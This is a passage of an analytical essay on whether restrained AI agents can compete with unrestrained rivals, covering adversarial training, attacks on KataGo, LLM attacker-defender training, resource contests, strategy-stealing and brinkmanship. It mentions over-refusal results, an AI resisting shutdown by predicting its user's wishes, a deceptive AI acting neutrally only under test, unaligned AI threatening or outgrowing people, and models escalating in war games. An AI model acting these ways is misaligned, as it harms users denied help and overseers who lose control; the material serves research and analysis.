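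2. Both agents act in the same simulation. The robot earns a reward for walking well, and the adversary earns the negative of that reward.
3. The designers freeze the adversary and train the robot to cope with its pushes.
4. They then freeze the robot and train the adversary to find pushes that now hurt most.
5. They repeat the last two steps many times.

The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the adversary as a search for "hard examples", the sequences of events that lead to the worst rewards. The robot practices mostly on these sequences, which random pushes would rarely produce.

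In theory, training against an adaptive adversary should end at a minimax equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that this equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks, because the optimization problem has no simple shape that training can follow to the solution. It proposes starting with an adversary that acts largely at random and making it more rational as the robot improves.

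An adversary that is too strong too early can ruin the training. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several versions of adversarial training for vehicle control. The zero-sum versions did poorly on safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. A version that also rewarded the adversary for some cooperation, and averaged over past strategies, produced a safer and more conservative driver than ordinary training did.

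*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews later criticism of Pinto's approach. Training can be unstable even in simple linear problems, and the original method doesn't measure risk, so it can't deliberately avoid catastrophes. A robot that walks well on average against the adversary may still have a small chance of a terrible fall that barely affects the average.

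### Restraint as a defense against an imaginary opponent

Some restrained agents optimize for a worst case even though nobody trained them against an opponent. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) study agents that are penalized for straying from a base distribution, like the softer alternative to a quantilizer. They prove that maximizing reward minus this penalty is the same as maximizing reward against an adversary who may alter the rewards within certain limits.

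For a single choice, write P for the agent's policy, D for the base distribution, r(a) for the reward of action a, and t for the strength of the penalty. Δ(a) is the amount the adversary takes away from the reward of action a. Then:

Σ P(a) r(a) − t × KL(P‖D) = min over Δ of Σ P(a) (r(a) − Δ(a)), where Σ D(a) e^(Δ(a)/t) ≤ 1

The condition on the right limits the adversary, which has to raise the reward of other actions if it cuts the reward of one. It can cut the reward of rare actions further, from at most about 0.7t for an action that D takes half the time to about 4.6t for one that D takes 1% of the time. This roughly matches the concern that motivates quantilizers, that the objective is most likely to be badly wrong about unusual actions.

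Suppose an agent chooses between two funds. It expects to earn $20,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. The base distribution assigns each fund a probability of one half, and t is $10,000.

| How often the agent picks the first fund | Average if its estimates are right | Worst average this adversary can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (imitation) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 73% (penalized agent) | $17,300 | $16,200 |
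| 100% (maximizer) | $20,000 | $13,100 |

The adversary does best against the penalized agent by taking $3,800 from the first fund and adding $6,200 to the second. Both funds then earn $16,200, so the agent can't improve its result by changing how often it picks each one. Compared with the maximizer, the agent earns $2,700 less when its estimates are right and $3,100 more in the worst case.

Risk aversion has a similar interpretation, in which the adversary changes probabilities instead of rewards. The agent whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w) values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. An agent that cares only about average wealth would value the gamble at the same amount if an adversary could lower the chance of winning but had to pay the agent $100 times the KL divergence between the new odds and the old. The adversary's best move is to cut the chance to 27%, which leaves the agent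 with an average of $27 from the gamble and about $11 from the adversary, or $38 in total.

Quantilizers are likewise the best defense against an adversary who can hide costs in any actions, provided the average cost under the base distribution D stays fixed. So the performance these agents give up when there is no adversary can be necessary for the best defense against a particular opponent.

A real rival might not resemble that opponent. Suppose it takes $7,000 from the first fund and leaves the second alone. This breaks the condition in the formula, because the rival has given nothing back. The penalized agent averages about $12,200, well below its guarantee of $16,200, while the maximizer gets $13,000. The penalized agent does worse because the penalty makes it put more money into the second fund, which is still the worse one.

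Designers also have to choose how strong the imaginary opponent should be. Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where picking up a pill earned 5 points and stepping in water lost 1. A strong penalty protected the agent against larger changes in the rewards but lowered its guaranteed score. With a weak penalty, the agent behaved almost like a maximizer. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021), simulated robots were trained on a deliberately altered reward and then tested on the true one. On a running task, some reward for varying their actions improved the robots' performance, but too much made it worse.

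### A weak player that beats KataGo

Tony Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo should have been hard to exploit, because it was far stronger than any human, nothing limited how hard it optimized, and it had learned by playing itself. In its idealized form, self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

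"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query the copy's neural network but couldn't see its weights. Its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo made terrible mistakes, mostly involving groups of stones that form a loop. The adversary didn't play well in general, and it lost to amateurs.

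More thinking time helped KataGo less than one might expect. With 10 million search steps per move, it still lost 72% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer was already using the first, which started a small share of practice games, initially 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions like those in the attack. The second was closer to Pinto's method. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against an adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

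All three looked reasonable until someone trained a new adversary against them:

| Program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
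| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, gives the 27% figure. Each adversary was trained differently, so the rows don't show a steady trend. But they don't support the idea that KataGo needed only a little more training. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks to its training, and another adversary still won more than half of its games.

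In the nine-round experiment, training made KataGo harder to attack but didn't protect it from new adversaries. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had trained against, using 256 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had never played the earlier versions. With less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, this adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, already a superhuman setting, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The last adversary in the nine rounds was trained with more compute, about 26% of the program's, and won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

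Most of the successful attacks were variations on the loop. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn how in a short lesson. KataGo seems to have learned the particular examples without learning what they had in common. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, beating the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps without using a loop.

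There seems to be no published test of these attacks on KataGo's newest versions. Its latest major release added support for transformers, which are reportedly much stronger for the same computing power. The vision transformer's results suggest that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much larger transformer would.

The Go results are mixed evidence about how a restrained agent would fare against a full optimizer. The maximizer lost to a player that was far weaker against everyone else, so being the better optimizer doesn't guarantee a win against an opponent that can study it. But the adversary also had to optimize hard, and it found moves that no sensible player would make. A quantilizer based on human games could use those moves only after people had learned them, as several human experts since have.

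### Language models that attack and defend

Developers of language models have a similar problem with users who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They usually collect successful attacks, train the model to resist them, and start again when new attacks appear. Several recent projects train the attacker and defender together instead.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The attacks it found were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the two sides in turn, as Pinto did, freezing the attacker while the defender learns. On its own turn, the attacker trains to anticipate the defender's reaction.

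*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) argues that a zero-sum game is the wrong model for training a defender against an attacker. If the attacker wins whenever the defender gives a bad answer, it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. The paper's method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A third model judges which of two answers is better, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them.

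The table compares the original versions of two fairly small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by Self-RedTeam and by the main form of AdvGame. The attacks came from automated programs that adapt to the model they attack. Usefulness is the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests.

| Model and training | Success of readable attacks | Success of unreadable attacks | Helps with harmless requests | Usefulness |
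|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 48.8% | 61.6% | 100% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 40.3% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 10.0% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 49.0% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 34.5% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 12.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame cut the success of readable attacks by about three quarters or more, and both models became more useful by this measure. Some of that gain may come from extra practice on harmless requests rather than from training against an attacker. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

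But robustness still had drawbacks, especially for Llama, which went from helping with almost all of the harmless requests in one test to refusing about three in ten. These requests are designed to look suspicious, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process, so the model probably refuses ordinary ones less often. On another set of harmless requests, it was slightly more helpful than the original model. Another version of AdvGame, which scored each answer instead of comparing pairs, made Llama even more robust. The success rate of one set of ready-made attacks fell from 25% to 1.7%, but the model then helped with only 45.6% of the harmless requests in the first test, and its usefulness score fell to 20.7.

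The results are quite different for unreadable attacks, which aren't written in normal language. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam on Qwen and slightly better on Llama, so overall it was no improvement on the earlier method. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately excluded such attacks from training. They applied a KL penalty to both the attacker and the defender for straying from their original models, which kept the attacker's prompts close to ordinary text and made training easier. They suggest stopping unreadable attacks with a separate filter. That may well work, but the defender itself had learned to resist the kind of attacker its designers chose to train it against.

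### Attacks that are not on the list

A robust policy's guarantee covers only the possibilities its designers specified. Suppose a second kind of attack leaves policy A with 5 and policy B with 1. Designers who know only about the original attack choose B and expect to earn at least 6. If an adversary finds the second attack and uses it, B earns 1. Policy A, which takes no precautions, would have earned at least 2 against either attack.

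If the designers had known about both attacks, they could have guaranteed an average of 3.5 by choosing A with probability 5/8 and B otherwise, as long as the adversary couldn't see the choice before attacking. This mixture would average 9.25 in normal conditions, so it would have given up less performance there than B.

Defining every move an adversary can make isn't enough to secure an agent if nobody can check them all. The rules of Go define every legal move, but KataGo still lost to an adversary because its training covered only a tiny part of what the rules allow. Researchers could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win from the poker program Cepheus, but nobody can do that for Go, let alone for a language model. A defense that has stopped every known attack may therefore still fail against one that hasn't been tried.

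Attackers that beat one defense are a poor test of another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defended agents and tried 432 differently tuned attackers on them. The strongest 5% of attackers differed greatly from one defense to the next, so a fair test requires tuning new attackers for each defense. A company that tests its cautious agent only with attacks designed for another system will probably overestimate how safe the agent is.

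A new defense can also become a target. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) let attacking and defending agents revise their programs over eight generations, on a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers targeted the new defense. Each contest ran only once, so it isn't clear how often this would happen. But a list of the original robot's weaknesses could not have included weaknesses in the defense, because that software didn't exist yet.

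Part of the attacker's advantage in the Go experiments was that KataGo was frozen, so the adversary could play it any number of times and keep whatever worked. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an adversary is still learning to beat them, along with training against a much larger variety of attacks. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. A defender that updates still has to keep up with its attacker, which would be harder for an agent that needs human approval for every change to its behavior.

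## A side that gives up resources to a rival that gathers them

A defender that keeps updating and the attacker it has to keep up with both need computing power. Many restraints make an agent gather less of everything. For instance, a side-effect penalty can discourage it from acquiring money, land or machines. A rival may then take those resources and use them against it.

Economists model this as a contest in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews the main versions. "Fighting" usually means buying weapons, but economists use the same formulas for advertising and lobbying.

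### Capping effort in a contest

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and neither gets its effort back. A side that spends x against a rival's y nets an average of:

100x/(x + y) − x

Its best reply is to spend 10√y − y. If both sides reply this way, each spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25.

Now suppose one side never spends more than 4. Its rival's best reply is 16, so the capped side wins 20% of the time and nets 16, while the rival nets 64. Other caps work the same way:

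| One side's cap | Rival's best reply | Capped side wins | Capped side nets | Rival nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no effect) | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 16 | 24 | 40% | 24 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

With a cap of 4, the restrained side finishes 48 behind its rival but only 9 below what it would have earned without the cap. The rival gains 39, and 30 of that comes from effort the two sides no longer waste. If both sides capped their effort at 4, each would net 46. But either could then get 64 by breaking the cap, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

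Luck matters a lot in this contest. It matters less if efforts are squared, in which case two unrestrained sides each spend 50 and net nothing. Against a side capped at 4, the rival spends about 14 and wins 92% of the time. The capped side nets only 3.6 and the rival about 78, but the capped side still does better than it would unrestrained. The cap helps only if the rival knows about it. A rival that expects an unrestrained opponent spends 50, and the capped side loses 3.4 on average.

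Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these formulas from real conflicts when they wrote their survey. The examples therefore show how a cap can hurt or help, but not how large the effect would be in a real war or market.

### The paradox of power

In the other standard model, which underlies the arms race between maximin players and optimizers, the two sides split everything they produce in proportion to their weapons. If both optimize, each spends an amount equal to a quarter of their combined resources on weapons.

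Suppose one side starts with 140 and the other with 60. The average is 100, so each spends 50 on weapons. The rich side produces 90 and the poor side 10. They split the total evenly, so both end up with 50, even though the rich side started with more than twice as much.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, describes this tendency for poorer contenders to gain on richer ones. Poorer contenders have more reason to fight, so they put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In the example, the poor side spends 83% of its resources on weapons and the rich side spends 36%.

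The paradox fails when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in weapons makes a large difference to the result. The table raises each side's weapons to a power before working out the shares:

| Power | Rich side's weapons | Poor side's weapons | Rich side gets | Poor side gets | Rich side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 41 | 33 | 55% |
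| 4 | 75 | 60 | 46 | 19 | 71% |
| 6 | 76 | 60 | 52 | 13 | 80% |

The rich side starts with 70% of the resources. At a power of 4 it gets about 70% of the goods, and at 6 it gets a larger share. The poor side is already spending everything it has on weapons, so it can't spend more on them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the paradox may also fail if one side's product is more useful when combined with the other's.

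Being good at producing things can be a disadvantage in these models. Suppose the power is 1 and two sides start with 100 units of resources each, but one is four times as productive. It gives up four times as many goods for each weapon it buys, so it buys half as many weapons as its rival. It makes 93% of all the goods but ends up with only a third of them.

A restrained side can't count on the paradox of power, which depends on the poorer side's willingness to fight harder. Suppose the side with 140 refuses to spend more than 10 on weapons. The side with 60 then does best by spending about 35, and it takes 78% of the goods. The restrained side ends up with 35 in goods, the same as if it had started with 60 and its rival with 140, because wealth that a side won't use to defend itself only adds to what its rival can win.

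### When the rival grows faster

These contests happen once. If the sides also reinvest, a small difference in growth rates can matter more than how hard they fight. For example, two sides might start with equal resources, with the restrained side's growing by 10% a period and its rival's by 20%.

| Periods | Restrained side's share of resources | Its chance of winning if strength enters squared | Defensive advantage needed for even odds |
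|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 15% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 15% | 3% | 5.7 |
| 40 | 3% | 0.1% | 32 |

A defensive advantage of 5.7 means that each unit of the restrained side's strength counts as much as 5.7 units of its rival's. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, defenders usually but not always have some advantage. A rival that keeps growing faster will eventually outweigh a fixed advantage.

Giving up resources once is much less harmful. If two sides start with equal resources and one gives up half of its share, then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps a third of the total indefinitely. A small recurring delay does more damage. Suppose both sides start equal again, but the rival doubles its resources every ten days while the restrained side takes eleven because of a one-day human review. After 330 days the rival has doubled 33 times and the restrained side 30 times, so the restrained side has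 an eighth as much.

Growth can also stop. If nothing is left to gather after ten periods, the slower side in the table keeps 30%, as long as it can defend what it has.

The slower side might foresee this and prefer to fight early. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that war can be rational even when a settlement would be better for both sides today, because fighting changes their positions long afterwards. A side that has a 50% chance of winning now and expects a 3% chance in 20 periods has a strong reason not to wait.

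### Why most goals favor taking more

A rival can gather resources without valuing them for their own sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent in a universe made of separate regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds these values up. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and some actions produce more resources than they use. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later produce more than they took.

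Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could extract resources there at a net gain. If those resources would let it get a better result elsewhere than it could get without them, every one of its best plans extracts something from that region, whatever the agent wants elsewhere. This is because any plan that takes nothing from the region goes without its resources, and the agent has a better plan that uses them.

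Their example is a universe of ones and zeros. The agent can permanently destroy a digit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If one of those regions contains 0000 and a region it doesn't care about contains 1011, the agent destroys all four digits in the second region and turns the first into 1111. If it also cared about the second region, it would still change or destroy nearly every zero there. People living in that region would probably dislike either result.

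The agent leaves a region alone if extracting its resources would use up more than it yields, or if it values the region's present state more than the gain. Otherwise it uses the region even when richer ones exist elsewhere, because it can use those too. It may trade with a region's inhabitants, but only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force.

A side-effect penalty can give an agent a reason, which it otherwise lacks, to leave a region alone. For this to work, the penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could achieve with the region's resources, so the region is least safe when its resources are most useful. Even if the penalty is large enough, a rival without one takes the resources the restrained agent left and becomes stronger.

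Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a perfect maximizer that can predict the results of its actions. Their model treats other agents only as things to predict, so it doesn't show who would win a race for the same region. Turner has proved related results without dividing the world into regions. In a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown, and the tendency to seek power becomes more widespread as more power is at stake.

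Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much, because it isn't always possible to say which of an agent's options gives it the most power. That seems a fair criticism of predictions about particular actions. But in a contest over money or computing power, it is usually clear which option brings in more.

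### The strategy-stealing assumption

Careful people could have their own AI systems gather resources too. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. Jessica Taylor argued that people could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. They could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. The groups and the AI would then be 100 equal players dividing a fixed amount of influence, so by symmetry each could expect 1% of it.

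This argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might start by buying land and computers. People who don't yet know what they want can buy the same things and choose how to use them afterwards.

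The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument in game theory about what a player could do with the opponent's strategy. People's own AI systems would look for good strategies by the same methods as the rival AI and find them independently. People would not have to watch the rival and copy its moves, which would be useless if its first move were a surprise attack. Taylor's theorems cover only narrow kinds of games, and one of them assumes that people know the other players' strategies in advance, so the symmetry between the two sides still has to be argued for in the real world.

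Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people might know how to build very capable AI systems but not how to make them pursue human goals. Building such a system would then be the best strategy, but only someone who shared the system's goals could benefit. A similar problem can arise if institutions that chase simple measures of success are more effective than the rest.

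Several of the other failures come from people's vulnerability. An AI can threaten to release a plague, but people can't threaten the AI with one. If AI systems do whatever their users want, an attacker can also try to change what those users want, and simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated values. An agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't, so it might control only 1% of the resources and still demand half of everything.

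People may also invest less of their resources in the long-run future than an AI does. If the AI invests everything and people invest only a tenth, the AI's 1% of the resources becomes about 9% of the investment. Unaligned AIs with explicit goals might merge those goals into a compromise and cooperate better than people do. Future generations may not share their ancestors' values, although Christiano worries less about this. He is also unsure what the best strategies would be for civilizations inside computer simulations.

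Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. His more convincing point may be that a large majority doesn't need to match a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from using them. That requires people to notice the danger in time and agree on what to do.

Quantilizers and side-effect penalties deliberately rule out or discourage some strategies that an unaligned AI can still use, so 99 groups of restrained agents might gain much less than 99% of the influence. How much less depends on whether the restricted strategies are the best ones for gaining influence.

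### Obeying people and keeping up

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals on LessWrong, objects that even aligned AI systems may be unable to use a rival's strategies if they defer to people. Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and leave people in control. An AI can do this by serving its user's short-term preferences, without planning for what it thinks the user should ultimately want. But an unaligned AI can plan decades ahead with superhuman skill.

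Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player can see that the program is getting better positions, but can't match it without handing over every move to another program that optimizes only for winning. Similarly, people may have to choose between understanding their AI's decisions and keeping up with their rivals. Dai also suspects that "short-term preferences" sounds both safe and competitive only because it covers two things, narrow requests such as scheduling an appointment, which seem safe, and acquiring whatever will be useful later, which seems competitive.

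Christiano replies that he means the broader kind. People want to gain resources and stay in control of them, including in the short term. If a user expects a rival's resources to prove more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, the AI would serve that user better by gathering what the rival gathers. It would rely on the preferences the user would have after thinking carefully, and on everything the unaligned AI could work out about gaining influence.

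This answers the objection best for resources that people can recognize, such as money and computers. It is weaker when a strategy's value is too subtle for people to judge, because the AI must then act on its own prediction of what they would approve. Dai points out that such an AI might resist a real attempt to switch it off because it predicts that its user would, on reflection, want it to continue. Christiano accepts that designers may want to guarantee corrigibility even in cases where people would, on reflection, prefer an AI without it. An AI with that guarantee is easier to correct, but it will sometimes have to stop while its rival keeps going.

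### Does an AI serve every goal equally well?

An AI can also weaken people's position by being better at some of their goals than at others. If it is excellent at raising profits but poor at improving health, resources will tend to flow toward profits, even if people care just as much about health.

Evan Hubinger, who posts on LessWrong as evhub, suggests testing for this with a variant of attainable utility preservation, the side-effect penalty based on what an agent could achieve on other goals. The designers give the same optimization method to many different goals and calculate how much each goal gains compared with doing nothing:

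spread = standard deviation of [value for goal y when the method pursues y − value for goal y when it does nothing], taken over all goals y

The original penalty averages the size of the changes. Hubinger instead measures how much the gains differ, and a method with a small spread is value-neutral. Suppose two methods produce these gains:

| Method | Profit | Clicks | Health | Trust | Average gain | Spread |
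|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Both methods are equally useful on average, but method B favors the goals that are easy to measure.

The test might help with Dai's objection that some strategies an AI needs to compete may be hard to explain to a human overseer. Hubinger suggests that if the AI could prove a strategy was value-neutral, the overseer could allow it without the usual evaluation. The designers would still have to check separately that the AI had the right goals.

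Impossible goals distort the spread because no method can do much for them. Adding "build perpetual motion machines", with a gain of zero, raises method A's spread from 0 to 4 even though A treats the other goals equally. Designers could try to adjust for how achievable each goal is, but Hubinger isn't sure how. A deceptive AI might also behave neutrally only during tests. To address this, he proposes inspecting the AI's internal algorithm instead of its behavior, and making sure that the AI doesn't plan beyond its immediate task. Other researchers doubt that an AI's method of optimizing can be separated cleanly from its goals.

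A low spread is also not evidence that a method is strong. A method that does nothing for any goal has a spread of zero and would lose to almost any rival. For a contest, designers would also need to check the average gain.

### Values that only expand

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could still lose to other values in the long run in a future where AI systems do nearly all the work and reliably pursue the goals they are given. His main worry is a rival that doesn't want a deal, unlike the sides in an arms race, who would all prefer to spend less and so have a reason to make one.

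His example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips would rather not waste material it could turn into paperclips, so it might agree to expand more slowly if others did too. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Other agents can't use that strategy without destroying most of what they hoped to gain.

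The value of a 1% speed advantage depends on whether latecomers can take what others have claimed. Suppose a careful civilization sets out ten years before the locusts, which travel 1% faster. The locusts overtake it after about 1,000 years and reach everything farther away first. The careful civilization keeps the places it has already reached if settled places are easy to defend, but otherwise it could lose those too.

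One commenter on the talk estimated that defenders have about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. Nobody has experience of war between galaxies, so the 80% is little more than a guess.

Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith thinks good values could also have more ordinary disadvantages. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies, or take time to reflect while others rush ahead. But he also notes that there may be no single ranking of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and a value system that wins one kind of contest may likewise lose another.

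He also acknowledges that a world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would probably need to be intelligent to survive against intelligent rivals, and they might be conscious and sometimes cooperate. But he thinks it plausible that unlimited competition would destroy most of what people care about, so he wouldn't want to risk it.

He tentatively answers that the best futures would require much control over competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values or limits on expansion and weapons. He finds this frightening too, because anyone powerful enough to enforce such rules could become a tyrant, stop useful experiments or make mistakes.

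Enforcement would be easiest while the forbidden agents were still weak. If they start with 1% of all resources and their holdings grow by 20% a period while everyone else's grow by 10%, they have about 5% of the total after 20 periods, 25% after 40 and half after 53.

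## Brinkmanship and the simulated nuclear crises of 2026

Enforcing a ban on dangerous agents means threatening anyone who breaks it. But if a war would ruin both sides, a rival may not believe that the enforcer would start one. Nuclear powers have had this problem since the 1950s. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state in this position could instead take a step that makes war slightly more likely.

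*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) devotes a chapter to "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes an example from one of Schelling's later books, in which two climbers who are roped together argue at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would jump to win the argument, but either can step closer to the edge, where one slip could kill them both. In this kind of contest, known as brinkmanship, the side that tolerates more shared risk tends to win.

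### How much risk each side will accept

Suppose a side gets 10 if it wins a dispute, 0 if it backs down and −10 if there is a disaster. If it stands firm, disaster follows with probability p, and otherwise its rival gives in. Standing firm then averages 10(1 − p) − 10p, which beats backing down as long as p is below 50%. A more cautious side that values disaster at −90 stands firm only up to a risk of 10%. In general, the most risk a side will accept is:

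critical risk = (value of winning − value of backing down) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

If both sides know all these numbers, the cautious side backs down at once and neither runs any risk. It loses the dispute, but by its own values that is better than facing a risk above 10%. A cautious side can still hold out for something it values highly. If winning were worth 90 to it, its critical risk would also be 50%.

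Brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, according to a roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. If leaders always keep control, escalating isn't dangerous, and the bolder side gains nothing by doing it.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

The political scientist Robert Powell studied brinkmanship in which neither side knows how much risk the other will accept. A cautious side may then have a reason to stand firm for a while, and a disaster becomes possible even though both sides behave sensibly.

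Suppose the cautious side, which values disaster at −90, can create a 6% risk. Its rival is either timid, with a critical risk of 5%, or bold, with a critical risk of 50%. A timid rival gives in before anything can go wrong. A bold one holds on, and if nothing goes wrong, the cautious side then backs down. If q is the chance that the rival is timid, the cautious side averages:

10q − 0.06 × 90 × (1 − q)

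This is above zero when q is above 35%. A side that valued disaster at only −10 would make the same challenge if q were above 6%. The cautious side therefore makes fewer challenges, but it no longer loses every dispute. It can also win some because its rival mistakes it for a bold side.

This protection comes from secrecy, which a restrained AI might not have. If its developers publish how strongly it avoids disaster, rivals can work out its critical risk.

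In another model, Powell lets the sides choose how much military power to use, and using more power raises the risk. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A defender with a reputation for caution should therefore expect a stronger attack. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) quotes a similar worry from Walter Slocombe, a defense official in the Clinton administration. Slocombe argued that, without missile defenses, aggressors might think they could make the United States abandon its commitments by threatening its cities.

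### Bargaining with a party that fears failure

Risk aversion can also weaken a side in ordinary bargaining, where the worst outcome is that the talks fail. John Nash's bargaining formula predicts the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' utility gains over no deal. Two risk-neutral parties dividing $100 get $50 each. If one party is cautious and values x dollars at √x, the predicted split maximizes √x × (100 − x), which gives the cautious party about $33. A much more cautious party, with a utility of x^0.1, gets about $9.

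In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally that, under Nash's formula and some of its main alternatives, a party does better if its opponent is more risk-averse, provided the possible agreements involve no risk.

Critical risk, the highest chance of failed talks a party would accept to hold out for its own demand, helps explain why. Suppose the party with square-root utility demands $50, while its rival offers it $33.33, keeping $66.67 for itself. The cautious party would accept up to an 18% chance of failed talks to get $50 instead of $33.33. Its rival would accept up to 25% to get $66.67 instead of $50. The cautious party has the lower critical risk, so it has more reason to make the next concession.

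Roth and Rothblum found an exception in 1982. If the agreement is a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal, risk aversion can increase that party's share. For example, suppose a joint venture needs one partner to put up its entire wealth of $25. The venture has a 50% chance of failing, in which case the partner loses the $25. If it succeeds, the partner gets its $25 back and the two partners divide a profit of $200. Under Nash's formula, a risk-neutral partner would get $112.50 of the profit, but a risk-averse partner whose utility is the square root of its wealth would get about $134. The other partner has to offer more to persuade a risk-averse partner to take the gamble.

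A state that must disarm before its rival does is in a similar position, because the deal could leave it defenseless. Its caution may help it get better guarantees. But in a crisis where the main danger comes from failing to agree, the same caution gives it a reason to settle for less.

### A tournament of language models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2024 studies that put language models into simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations and found that most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now old, and the findings concern how far they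 escalated, not whether restraint made them lose.

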